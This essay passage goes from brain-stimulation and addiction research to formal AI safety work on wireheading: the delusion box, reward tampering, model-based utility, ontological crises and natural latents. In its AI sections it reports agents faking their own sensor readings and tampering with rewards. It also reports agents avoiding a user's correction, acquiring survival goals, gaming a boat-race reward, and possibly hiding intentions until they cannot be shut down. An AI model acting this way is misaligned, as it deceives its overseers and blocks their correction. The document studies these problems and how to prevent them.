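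Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, studied how rats compare electrical stimulation of the brain with sugar. The rats chose between a burst of current and a squirt of sugar solution into the mouth, which drained out of the stomach so that they didn't fill up. One rat chose the sugar over bursts of 34 and 38 pulses, although it worked for those bursts when there was no sugar. The two rewards also added up. The rat gave up the sugar alone for a burst of 48 pulses, but it took a burst of 68 pulses to make it give up the sugar plus a 43-pulse burst.

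Shizgal and Conover then closed the drain. As their stomachs filled, the rats lost their preference for sugar plus current over the same current alone, and two of them came to prefer the current alone. But they valued the current as much as before. A lack of salt also made salty water more valuable to rats without changing the value of the current. Shizgal and Conover conclude that the brain weighs each kind of food by the body's needs, then converts the results into a common currency, and that the electrode adds directly to that currency. This would explain why some rats never seem to get enough stimulation. The explanation can't hold for every site in the brain, though, because Olds found some where hunger made rats press faster and others where male hormones did.

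Whether animals choose drugs that act on the reward circuits also depends on the alternatives. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* describes an experiment in which 94% of rats chose sweetened water over cocaine. The rats made only eight choices a day, according to the original report, *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007). But *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* cites an experiment in which monkeys chose cocaine over their only food almost every time for eight days, and lost 6–10% of their weight. Animals often choose a better alternative over a drug, but they may not choose food even when they need it.

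### People with electrodes in their brains

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes into patients' brains in 1950. His reports need careful reading, because the patients were few and seriously ill, and some of the experiments were abusive. In the most notorious, which Charles Moan and Heath published in 1972, they tried to make a 24-year-old gay man, known as B-19, attracted to women. They gave him a button that stimulated his septal area, and he pressed it up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him. Moan and Heath wrote that he was almost overwhelmed by euphoria, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who has reread these reports, points out that they describe sexual arousal and a desire to press again, with little sign that the stimulation itself felt wonderful.

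An earlier patient, a man with epilepsy whom Heath described in 1963, had several buttons connected to different parts of his brain. The button he pressed most made him feel that he was about to remember something. This irritated him, but he kept pressing because he wanted to get hold of the memory. Another button felt better, so the number of his presses did not show which button he enjoyed most.

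The clearest case of compulsion is a woman whom the neurologist Russell Portenoy and colleagues described in 1986. Surgeons had put an electrode in her thalamus, deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain, and she found that it also caused erotic feelings. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. But at times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back. She would hardly have begged for this if she had cared only about the stimulator, so she seems to have known that it was keeping her from her other goals.

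Drugs for Parkinson's disease provide evidence from far more people. The disease kills nerve cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward, and many patients take dopamine agonists, which mimic it. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) surveyed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and binge eating. They found at least one of these in 13.6% of patients, including 17.1% of those taking an agonist and 6.9% of the others. Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. A single survey also misses people whose problem has passed or hasn't started. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018), who followed 411 patients, estimated that about 46% developed such a problem within five years.

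These patients mostly want things in the world, such as a casino win or new shoes, rather than another tablet, though a smaller group takes far more medication than prescribed. Patients often hide their behaviour from their families and are ashamed of it, which suggests that they still care about their marriages and savings. The behaviour usually eases when doctors reduce the agonist. Quick recovery also suggests that the drug had made a few goals too strong and left the rest in place, because patients would have to relearn any goals that had disappeared.

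### Wanting and liking

Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the pull that makes an animal approach something and work for it, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it, though the two usually go together. He measures liking in rats from their faces, because a rat licks its lips when it tastes something sweet and gapes when it tastes something bitter. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine still like sugar, since they lick their lips when it touches their tongues, but they no longer want food and won't eat even if it means starving.

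Stimulation can also make an animal eat more without any sign that it enjoys the food more. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein studied rats that ate more when a current stimulated the side of the hypothalamus. The rats didn't lick their lips more, as they should have if the current had made the food tastier. If anything, they showed more signs of disgust.

*The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers made certain cells in rats' amygdala, a region involved in emotion, respond to light. They then shone light on those cells whenever a rat interacted with a particular object. The rats came to pursue that object, even when it was a metal rod that gave them shocks. But when the rats could switch on the light by itself, only seven of 29 worked for it. For most of them, the stimulation evidently made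 the object attractive without being rewarding on its own.

A rat may press a lever to stimulate its brain because it likes the stimulation, or only because each press makes it want another without ever satisfying it. We can't tell which from the number of presses. One experiment suggests that rats don't always want as much current as possible. *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows two rats that each had two levers, both of which gave a burst of current. One lever also made the current slightly stronger, and the other made it weaker. Both rats switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. Perhaps that range felt best, or perhaps a stronger current had unpleasant side effects.

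Human evidence supports Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. In 2006 Andrew Evans and colleagues scanned Parkinson's patients who were taking their medication compulsively. A dose released more dopamine in part of these patients' reward circuits than in other patients. The amount released correlated with how much they said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they said they liked it. The study was small and relied on patients being able to tell the two feelings apart.

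### Why changed reward should differ from changed senses

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also wrote *Reward button alignment*, divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns a model of the world from experience. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits that react to things like sugar, pain and warmth, and send out the signals that train the larger part. In his account, when something good happens, the concepts that were active at the time gain value. For example, a child who enjoys her grandmother's visits comes to value her grandmother as well as the feeling the visits give her.

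The learning can be written in a simple form:

new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's family has a value of 5, a press of a button delivers a reward of 10, and α is 0.2. The value of pressing starts at 0 and goes to 2, 3.6, 4.9 and 5.9, so it passes the family's on the fourth press. Nothing has happened to the value of the family. It has just lost the competition, which fits the woman who begged her relatives to take her stimulator away.

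A new sense is not part of this formula. A man who goes blind has to learn which sounds mean that his daughter has come in, but he keeps his concept of her and the value attached to it. Byrnes's account would also help explain why blind people who could recognise a partner through vibrations on the skin felt so little. The signal reached the learned concept but may not have reached inborn circuits that respond to a smile or a caress.

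In 1978 Grill and Norgren showed that rats still lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes after surgeons have disconnected everything above the brainstem, so these reactions don't need a cortex. An artificial signal can also give value to a neutral object. In *Laterodorsal tegmentum–ventral tegmental area projections encode positive reinforcement signals* (2021), two levers gave rats identical food pellets, but one also activated a pathway to their dopamine cells. The rats came to press mainly that lever. In *Nesfatin-1 decreases the motivational and rewarding value of food* (2020), mice offered sugar water and plain water took 84.6% of their drink from the sugar water, but only 53.3% when licking the plain water also stimulated their dopamine cells.

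Other findings show that the formula is too simple. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a certain lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to keep away from it. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, though they had never tasted salt while needing it, so the lever's value had changed without any new reward. Byrnes proposes that the learned part of the brain predicts "salt", and the inborn part judges that prediction by what the body needs now. If so, the brain works out part of a cue's learned value when the cue appears.

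Rewards also carry information. The mice in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024) poked their noses into a hole to have their dopamine cells stimulated. But when they had to work out which option was currently being rewarded, the same stimulation didn't affect their choices the way a real reward, a drop of water, did. The mice learned something about the task from the water but apparently not from the stimulation.

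The learned and inborn parts of the brain may also be less cleanly divided than Byrnes suggests. The scans of babies described earlier showed that some links between areas of the cortex are there from the start. Byrnes can accept inborn wiring as long as the contents are learned, but that makes his account harder to test. It is still the best explanation here of why reward should be different. Its main claim, that reward trains values and people then pursue what they value, doesn't depend on exactly where the boundary lies. Whether trained AI systems come to seek reward itself is a separate dispute.

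### Why many people decline

Many people who understand what an electrode could do don't want one, though they should if people simply wanted as much reward signal as possible. The nearest thing to a survey on this concerns Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84% of the students he asked thought a person should not connect to it. This is easy to explain on Byrnes's account. Someone imagining the machine judges it by her current values, because she hasn't yet received the reward that would change them. A parent, for example, might reject it because she would have to leave her children.

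People might also refuse the machine for other reasons, such as distrust of the technology or a preference for what they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine they were already in the machine and could leave. Nearly half said they would stay, so this preference probably explains some of the refusals. The machine also differs from an electrode in that it supplies a whole false life rather than only a signal.

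Byrnes's account also implies that a refusal may not last once someone has tried the stimulation a few times. Portenoy's patient is the hardest test of this, because she knew exactly how the stimulation felt. She kept using the stimulator, as the account predicts, but she also kept asking her family to withhold it.

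## The delusion box and goals computed from a world model

Just as electrodes gave rats control of a reward signal, a capable enough machine might be able to choose what its sensors show. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau argued that three of the four kinds of agent they considered would do this if they could, including any agent that seeks reward and any agent whose goal is about what it observes. Bill Hibbard replied the next year that an agent could avoid the problem by inferring the state of the world and valuing that instead of its reward or observations. His solution works in the cases he examined, but the agent needs a good model of the world.

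### An agent that can edit what it sees

Ring and Orseau imagine a mechanism, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent. The world sends out an observation, and the box applies a function d to it before the agent receives it:

what the agent observes = d(what the world sends).

At first d changes nothing, but the agent writes the program for d as part of each action, so it can make the box show a finished job or a perfect score whatever is happening outside. The box stands for any means of gaining this control, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the agent's reward. The agents are idealised, in that they have unlimited computing power and always take the action with the highest expected value according to their beliefs.

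Suppose an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, and the reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation. The agent has explored enough to suspect that there is a box, and it gives this a probability P. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1, it gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. So

value of using the box ≥ P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P.

If the agent leaves the box alone, it earns an average honest reward of r in a world that has a box. In a world without one, it can't possibly earn more than 1. So

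value of leaving the box alone ≤ rP + (1 − P).

Using the box is sure to be better once P is greater than rP + (1 − P), or P > 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At P = 0.8, the box is then worth at least 0.8 and honest work at most 0.68. The agent may well switch earlier, because the calculation assumes the best case for honest work. The threshold is higher for an agent that does well through honest work, reaching about 0.91 when r is 0.9. But it is below 1 whenever r is below 1, so an agent that can test the box and become sure that it works will end up using it.

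Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't remove the incentive to use the delusion box if the goal is about observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent succeeds when it has seen a certain sequence of observations, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If the agent would need ten steps to see that sequence without the box and three with it, using the box has the higher expected value when P, the probability that the box works, exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or 1 in 128. Another agent's only goal is to predict its next observation, so it makes the box show something easy to predict.

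The exception is an agent that wants to learn as much as it can about the world. It can't learn much from observations it wrote itself, so it mostly leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau suggest that this may be the best design for a general AI system. Hibbard objects that its goal is very specialised, whereas people want machines for many different purposes. The agent has no particular reason to do a task that doesn't help it learn.

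An agent that uses the box may still act in the world. The reward-seeking agent has to fake only its reward, so it can keep seeing everything else clearly. Ring and Orseau also consider a version in which the world can overwrite the agent's program with a simpler one that would lose the fake reward. The agent then has to prevent this, so it acquires a world goal as a means to a sensor goal and behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. Ring and Orseau argue this for a simplified case and don't prove it in general. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes further, arguing that such an agent would hide its intentions until it was too powerful for anyone to shut down.

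### Hibbard's dogs

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from his own motives. He can't see his dogs, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He wants them to be happy and judges from his mental model that they are, since he isn't observing them. If he watches a film that evening, it will show him things that aren't there, but he knows it is make-believe and won't change his mind about the dogs. He would avoid any delusion that left him mistaken about how they were doing.

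Hibbard proposes that an AI agent should do the same in two steps. It first infers a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then computes utility, its measure of how good things are, from the hidden states z that the model contains:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

The agent considers each possible state of the hidden part of the world, works out how good that state would be, and weights that value by how likely the state is. An agent that wants an apricot on a plate would therefore gain nothing by taping a photograph of an apricot over its lens.

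One of Hibbard's two examples amounts to guessing which side of a hidden coin is up. The coin keeps the same side up for four steps, then lands at random for the next four, and at each step the agent guesses which side will be up at the next step. A sensor shows the coin, but the agent also has a switch that makes the sensor show whatever the agent likes. This switch is its delusion box.

The agent first spends a training period learning how this world works. If it uses the switch for a step or two just after the coin has changed, then releases it, the sensor returns to the value it showed before the agent used the switch. Something other than the sensor must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for the coin. Hibbard defines the goal as matching "the environment variable that is observed", and in the learned model that variable is the coin, not the sensor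 reading.

With an honest sensor, the agent can predict the coin on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its average score is

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

If the agent keeps the switch on, it can't see the coin and scores 0.5, so it leaves the switch alone. If Hibbard had told it to match whatever the sensor showed, it could have made the sensor agree with every guess and scored 1 each time. In his other example, the agent uses two variables it can see to guess a third that no sensor shows. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calculates that it guesses correctly 99% of the time with unaltered sensors and 50% of the time with the delusion box. The method can therefore handle goals about things the agent never observes directly.

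As Hibbard acknowledges, two examples don't prove that the method works in general. The designers also have to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the description must later match something in that model. Hibbard imagines an agent that gets a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must find John Smith in its model, along with something that counts as his health. If nothing matches, it fails or keeps searching. The description may also match nothing in a new model, even if it matched the old one well.

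Even a utility function about the state of the world can favour delusion, because sensors are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, construct one that assigns maximum utility to any state in which the agent's sensor reports the maximum reward. Hibbard's method can therefore help only if the designers define the goal in terms of the dogs themselves rather than the agent's view of them.

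Hibbard proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent would not choose to replace its goal with one that is easier to satisfy, because it would judge the change by its current goal. He gives a similar reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He values his health and his wife, and he foresees that he would stop valuing them if he became addicted. But the proof assumes that nothing in the environment can rewrite the agent's program, and addictive drugs and electrodes seem to do something like this to people. The argument therefore explains refusing a first dose better than refusing a later one.

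### Choosing between two sensors

The difference between the two designs is easiest to see when an agent can choose its own sensor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has to latch a gate. Each attempt has a 0.6 chance of success, and a latched gate is worth 1 point. The robot can make a second attempt, which subtracts 0.3 points. It can use an accurate sensor or one that always reports "success".

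Suppose the robot has a world goal, a latched gate. With the accurate sensor, it tries again only if the first attempt fails, so its expected score is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.72.

With the stuck sensor, the agent can't detect a failed attempt. If it always tried twice, it would latch the gate with a probability of 0.84, but the deduction for the second attempt would lower its expected score to 0.54. Trying only once is better, with an expected score of 0.60. The agent therefore keeps the accurate sensor, and would give up as much as 0.12 of its expected score to do so.

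A robot with a sensor goal succeeds when its sensor reports success. The accurate sensor is worth 0.72 to this robot too, but the stuck sensor always reports success, so it is worth 1. The robot therefore picks the stuck sensor, and would accept a penalty of up to 0.28 to get it.

The accurate sensor is valuable to the first robot because the robot can use it to learn when to try again. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes agents that count this kind of value, judging an action by its immediate payoff plus the value of the information it brings. The paper treats it as reasonable to assume that an agent can always observe her own utility. The robot with the stuck sensor can't observe its own utility, since it never learns whether the gate is latched.

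Information is worth something only if the robot can use it. If a second attempt carried a penalty of more than 0.6, the robot would never make one. Both sensors would then be worth 0.60, so a robot with a world goal would have no reason to prefer the accurate one. Similarly, Hibbard notes that in a completely predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe, though he thinks the real world is too random for this to happen. So an agent that doesn't care which sensor it has may still have a world goal. There is much more reason to doubt that it does if it gives something up to get a sensor it knows is broken.

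### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

Everitt and colleagues, who designed the grid world with fake diamonds, distinguish two kinds of tampering. An agent can tamper with its reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward, or it can feed that function false information. Their examples of the first kind include electrodes in rats' brains and a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run any code by making certain moves. The delusion box is an example of the second kind, and so are virtual-reality headsets, which partly fool people's reward functions.

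An agent can also exploit a badly written reward function without tampering with anything. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) cites an AI system that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in a small circle, hitting the same targets for points.

The two kinds of tampering need different remedies. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent starts with a faulty reward function that rewards it for collecting rocks, although its designers want diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary reward-seeking agent changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects them all.

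The remedy is for the agent to judge every future outcome by its current reward function. It then gains nothing directly by changing the function, because it will still score outcomes with the current one. But an agent that expects a new reward function to change its later behaviour has a reason to protect the current one. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe another version that plans as if its current reward function would guide all its future actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. It also has no reason to guard its reward function against accidents, so designers have to decide whether accidental changes or resistance to correction is the greater risk.

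Neither version prevents tampering with the inputs, because the current reward function would give a fake diamond as many points as a real one. Everitt and Hutter think corrupted observations are harder to deal with because they occur earlier in the causal chain, where the agent can't observe them. To address this, Everitt and colleagues use Hibbard's method and base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what it sees.

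The incentive to tamper also depends on how the designers arrange the sensors. An agent that shares a camera with its reward function partly blinds itself when it fills the view with fake diamonds, but if the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fool that one and still see where it is going. Everitt and Hutter add that a clever agent might build new sensors and use what it learns from them to control what the old ones detect. Their idealised agents don't do this, because they consider only plans that use their original sensors and actions. How to guarantee the same of a real system is an open question.

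### Learning the goal from the reward

Hibbard's method requires designers to express a goal in terms of the agent's internal model. This may be very hard if the model is inside a neural network they can't interpret. Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose value reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats its reward as evidence about an unknown utility function.

This isn't enough by itself, because the agent can fake the evidence. In Everitt and Hutter's example, an agent playing chess thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth 1. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. A reward of 1 for losing fits only the second possibility, so the agent would conclude that losing is worth 1. It therefore gives this plan a value of 1 and prefers it to a neutral result, which is worth 0 in either case. Everitt and Hutter prove that an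 agent of this kind, with no further restriction, values actions exactly as an ordinary reward-seeking agent does.

They add a restriction that compares two predictions about each state an action could lead to. One prediction, B, gives the probability of each reward that the sensor might report. The other, C, gives the probability that the state deserves that reward, according to what the agent currently believes about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if

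B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might produce. If the agent loses and rigs its sensor, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, but C gives it only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed but has an expected value of

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

which is worse than a neutral result. The agent therefore tries not to lose.

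Under this rule, the agent can't take an action that it expects to shift its beliefs about the utility function in a particular direction, so designers don't have to list every way of tampering. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change someone's mind about whether there is any, but deciding to look shouldn't. Someone who holds up a picture of milk while opening the door has arranged to see milk whether or not there is any.

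The proposal assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor is accurate, which the designers have to ensure. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out C from B in a few states where the designers are certain that the sensor is accurate. The proposal also assumes that the agent has at least one permitted action and that its rewards arrive intact unless it deliberately interferes with them. The proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

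Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states and ten possible utility functions. The ordinary agent always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck on the highest reward. The restricted agent inferred C accurately from two states where the sensor worked properly, and kept to permitted actions, which under most settings involved no tampering. The rule can still miss some tampering. If the correct reward for a neutral position is 0, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test. This does no harm when the agent has only one move to make, but an agent with more games to play would no longer have a working sensor.

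### When the sensors mislead the model

These designs mainly try to stop the agent from deceiving itself, but a sensor can also break, or someone else can interfere with it. As Levine notes, an AI agent learns its world model during training rather than having engineers build it by hand. If the training data includes false readings, the agent may learn a false model and act on it, even if its goal for the world is good.

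The agent can allow for this if it knows that its sensors may be unreliable. In the apricot example, an image from a trusted camera raised the agent's belief from 0.5 to 0.95. Suppose the agent now thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has taped a photograph of an apricot over the lens. The image then has a probability of 0.975 if the apricot is there and 0.525 if it isn't, so the agent's belief should rise only to

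0.975 ÷ (0.975 + 0.525) = 0.65.

But the agent can't tell from this image alone how likely the tape is. A scale under the plate would help, unless the same person has put a stone on it. S.B., who gained sight at 52, was better off when he couldn't make sense of the lathe, because he could run his hands over it.

A fault that is present from the start and never goes away is the hardest to detect. Hibbard's agent discovered the coin because its sensor was accurate whenever the agent let go of the switch. If the sensor had been stuck from the start, the agent would have had no evidence that there was a coin, and its goal would have had nothing to match. Everitt and colleagues point out more generally that an agent's beliefs can't contain information that was never in its history of actions and observations. An agent trained to predict its observations also has no reason to track progress on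 a task if no future observation could reveal it. Basing reward on beliefs works in Everitt and colleagues' diamond world because the agent's view is clear at first and the agent can remove the fakes later.

Improving a faulty model can also cause trouble, because if an agent computes its utility from its model, a better model may change what it pursues. Hibbard warns that the agent might therefore try to prevent the updates that would bring its goal closer to what its designers meant. Everitt and colleagues find a similar incentive, and suggest that the agent should plan as if its present model would stay in use. This removes its reason to interfere with its own learning, but also its reason to stop someone else from corrupting the model.

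Engineers might try to check an agent's model by observing its behaviour. Levine describes a theorem about agents that respond almost optimally to many changes in their surroundings, including changes that hide some of their inputs. Under certain conditions, the behaviour of such an agent reveals an approximate causal model of the parts of the world that affect its utility. But the engineers have to know the agent's utility function first, and here they are unsure of it. If the agent cares only about the camera image, it may only need to model a photograph over the lens.

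## Carrying a goal over to a new world model

Hibbard's agent judges its success by its world model, and new senses can change that model as well as the sensor readings. Suppose a villager wants clean water, by which she means clear water. Through a borrowed microscope, she sees that clear water can be full of living things, and she has to decide what "clean" means now. Adults who lose a hand mostly avoid this problem because their brains seem to keep the old map of the body, but an AI system that replaces its whole model might face it.

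### When the old states disappear

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. The agent can't plan until it has some way to apply the old goal to the new states.

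A goal about sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the possible readings stay the same when only the model changes. De Blanc finds such a goal unsatisfactory, because people build agents to change things in the world.

He proposes translating the goal instead. The old and new models each have a fixed number of hidden states. For each action, a model has a table T of the chances of moving from one state to another. It also has a table A of the chances of each sensor reading in each state. The procedure looks for a map, φ, that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over the old ones. The agent can then calculate

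value of a new state = Σ φ(old state | new state) × value of the old state.

To find φ, the procedure also looks for a return map, ψ, from old states to new ones. A good pair of maps lets either model stand in for the other. For example, the agent can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating its state into the old model, applying the old table, and translating the result back. The answer should match the new table. The same should work in the other direction, and the translated states should predict the same sensor readings. The procedure minimises the total mismatch,

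Σ over actions [D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as one becomes a worse substitute for the other. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description. His printed formula has an extra map in each, which makes the tables impossible to multiply.) A program starts with random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total until it can't find any more.

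### A corridor that gains a square

De Blanc tries this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the program was:

| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Value |
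|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

So the agent still goes to the right end, as almost anyone would expect.

The result for the middle square is less reassuring. The corridor looks the same from either end, so there is no reason to match that square with one neighbour more than the other. The small difference probably comes from the search, which settled on different answers from different starting points.

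That does no harm to an agent that wants the right end, but it could matter to one with another goal. Suppose instead that the agent believes the corridor has five squares, wants to stand on the middle one, and then learns that there are only four. De Blanc's return map gives the second square a value of 0.270 and the third 0.283, so the agent walks to the third, although both are equally close to the middle of the corridor.

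The goal has also lost more than two-thirds of its value. If the agent had given the left end a value of 0.5 as well, it would have preferred the middle before the discovery but would now go to the left end. This might be sensible if the agent cared about being exactly in the middle, since no square is there any more, but it would be silly if the agent wanted to keep away from the doors at both ends. The procedure can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the values of the states, not the reasons for them.

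De Blanc also requires the map to depend only on how the states behave, not on what the programmers have called them. If a model contained a real apricot and a fake that arose in the same ways, gave the same readings and responded to every action in the same way, the procedure could swap them without making the map a worse fit, and an agent that had wanted the real apricot might end up wanting the fake.

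De Blanc assumes that the sensors and motors stay the same, which is the biggest gap for an agent whose senses change. He leaves the problem of replaced sensors and motors to later researchers. If a kitchen scale replaces a camera, the procedure has no way to compare images with grams. It could ignore the readings and match states by what the actions do. That would probably be enough in the corridor, because an agent that keeps stepping left always ends up at the left end. Another option is to use the old sense alongside the new one for a while, as S.B. did when he felt the lathe and then looked at it.

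The procedure also takes too much computation for large models, and de Blanc presents it as a first attempt.

### Valuing things that may not exist

Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people's values raise a similar problem. He imagines an AI system that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. He would hate that world if he knew about the genocide, but the pictures don't show it. If he marks down only the worlds where mass graves appear in news broadcasts, the system may conclude that he prefers genocides nobody reports.

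Wentworth does not want a genocide to happen, whether or not he hears about it. He might also want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if he never finds out whether they are. He values the happiness of people he will never meet or affect, so nobody could learn how much he cares about them by watching his choices.

A person may value hidden variables in his own model of the world, and some of these may match nothing outside it. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. An AI system with an accurate model of the world would find no ghosts to make happy, and if it used this person's model instead, it would make bad predictions. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is to work out which variables in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to the ones a person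 values, and what "correspond" means. Hibbard's agent faces a version of this problem when it has to find John Smith in a model it has learned for itself.

Some people base much of their morality on their ancestors' approval. Suppose one of them stops believing that her ancestors still exist. She might give up every value that rested on them. She might keep the values and drop the reason, or decide that pleasing her ancestors now means honouring their memory. Or she might keep most of her values but stop doing the few things she did only for her ancestors' sake. Each option carries something over, and which she should choose seems to depend on what else she cares about, so a general formula for matching an old world model to a new one probably can't settle it for her.

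Goals about trees are more promising. Studying one tree reveals something about others, so Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model would notice the pattern. If he is right, such goals have a good chance of surviving a change of model.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee such a match. An earlier essay, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, introduces the idea with two drawings. Alice draws random green and purple lines, then sends Bob a copy with only the green ones, and he adds his own purple lines. The green lines explain everything the finished pictures have in common, and anyone can identify them from either picture.

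In the mathematical version, Alice and Bob each have a model of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Their models predict the same observations of these parts but may contain different hidden variables. Alice's variable, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. It explains everything the two parts have in common, so once Alice knows Λ, learning about one part tells her nothing more about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
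2. She could work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container very nearly meets both conditions. Any small region of the gas gives a good estimate of the temperature. Once someone knows the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one region give almost no further information about the motions in a distant one.

If Alice's variable Λ meets both conditions, any hidden variable Bob uses must determine it, as long as his variable also explains everything the two parts have in common. This is because Λ can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable has to account for all of that.

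No weaker conditions would give Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, since someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. If Λ can't be determined from X₁, it can't be determined from Bob's variable either. The same is true if he uses X₂.

Real variables seldom meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far they fall short in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let ε₁ be how much of the connection between X₁ and X₂ Bob's variable leaves unexplained, and let ε₂ be the most uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing just one of the parts. Then

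uncertainty about Λ for someone who knows Bob's variable ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

In one worked example, Carol starts with no idea of a coin's bias. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. From the second batch, she can nearly always tell which side won the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The bias fully explains the connection between the batches, so ε₁ is 0. Someone who knows the bias should therefore have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first batch.

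### A camera, a scale and an apricot

The same reasoning shows how a goal could outlast a sensor. Suppose a camera and a scale each report correctly 90% of the time whether there is an apricot on the plate, and their mistakes are independent. An agent starts with even odds, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After a reading from either instrument it is 90% sure, which leaves

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

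One reading from each instrument leaves the agent with an average of 0.26 bits of uncertainty. The instruments agree 82% of the time, and the agent is then almost 99% sure. When they disagree, the agent is back to even odds. Ten independent readings leave only about 0.003 bits of uncertainty.

If the camera breaks when the agent has one reading from each instrument, the agent's uncertainty rises from 0.26 bits back to 0.47. But the apricot is still in its model, and the scale still provides evidence about it. With ten independent readings from each instrument, losing the camera would barely increase the agent's uncertainty.

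The guarantee of a match in another model depends on the same numbers. With one reading from each instrument, ε₂ is 0.47, so the theorem allows up to 0.94 bits of uncertainty. The agent started with only 1 bit of uncertainty, so this is almost no guarantee. If X₁ is ten camera readings and X₂ is ten scale readings, the limit falls to about 0.005 bits.

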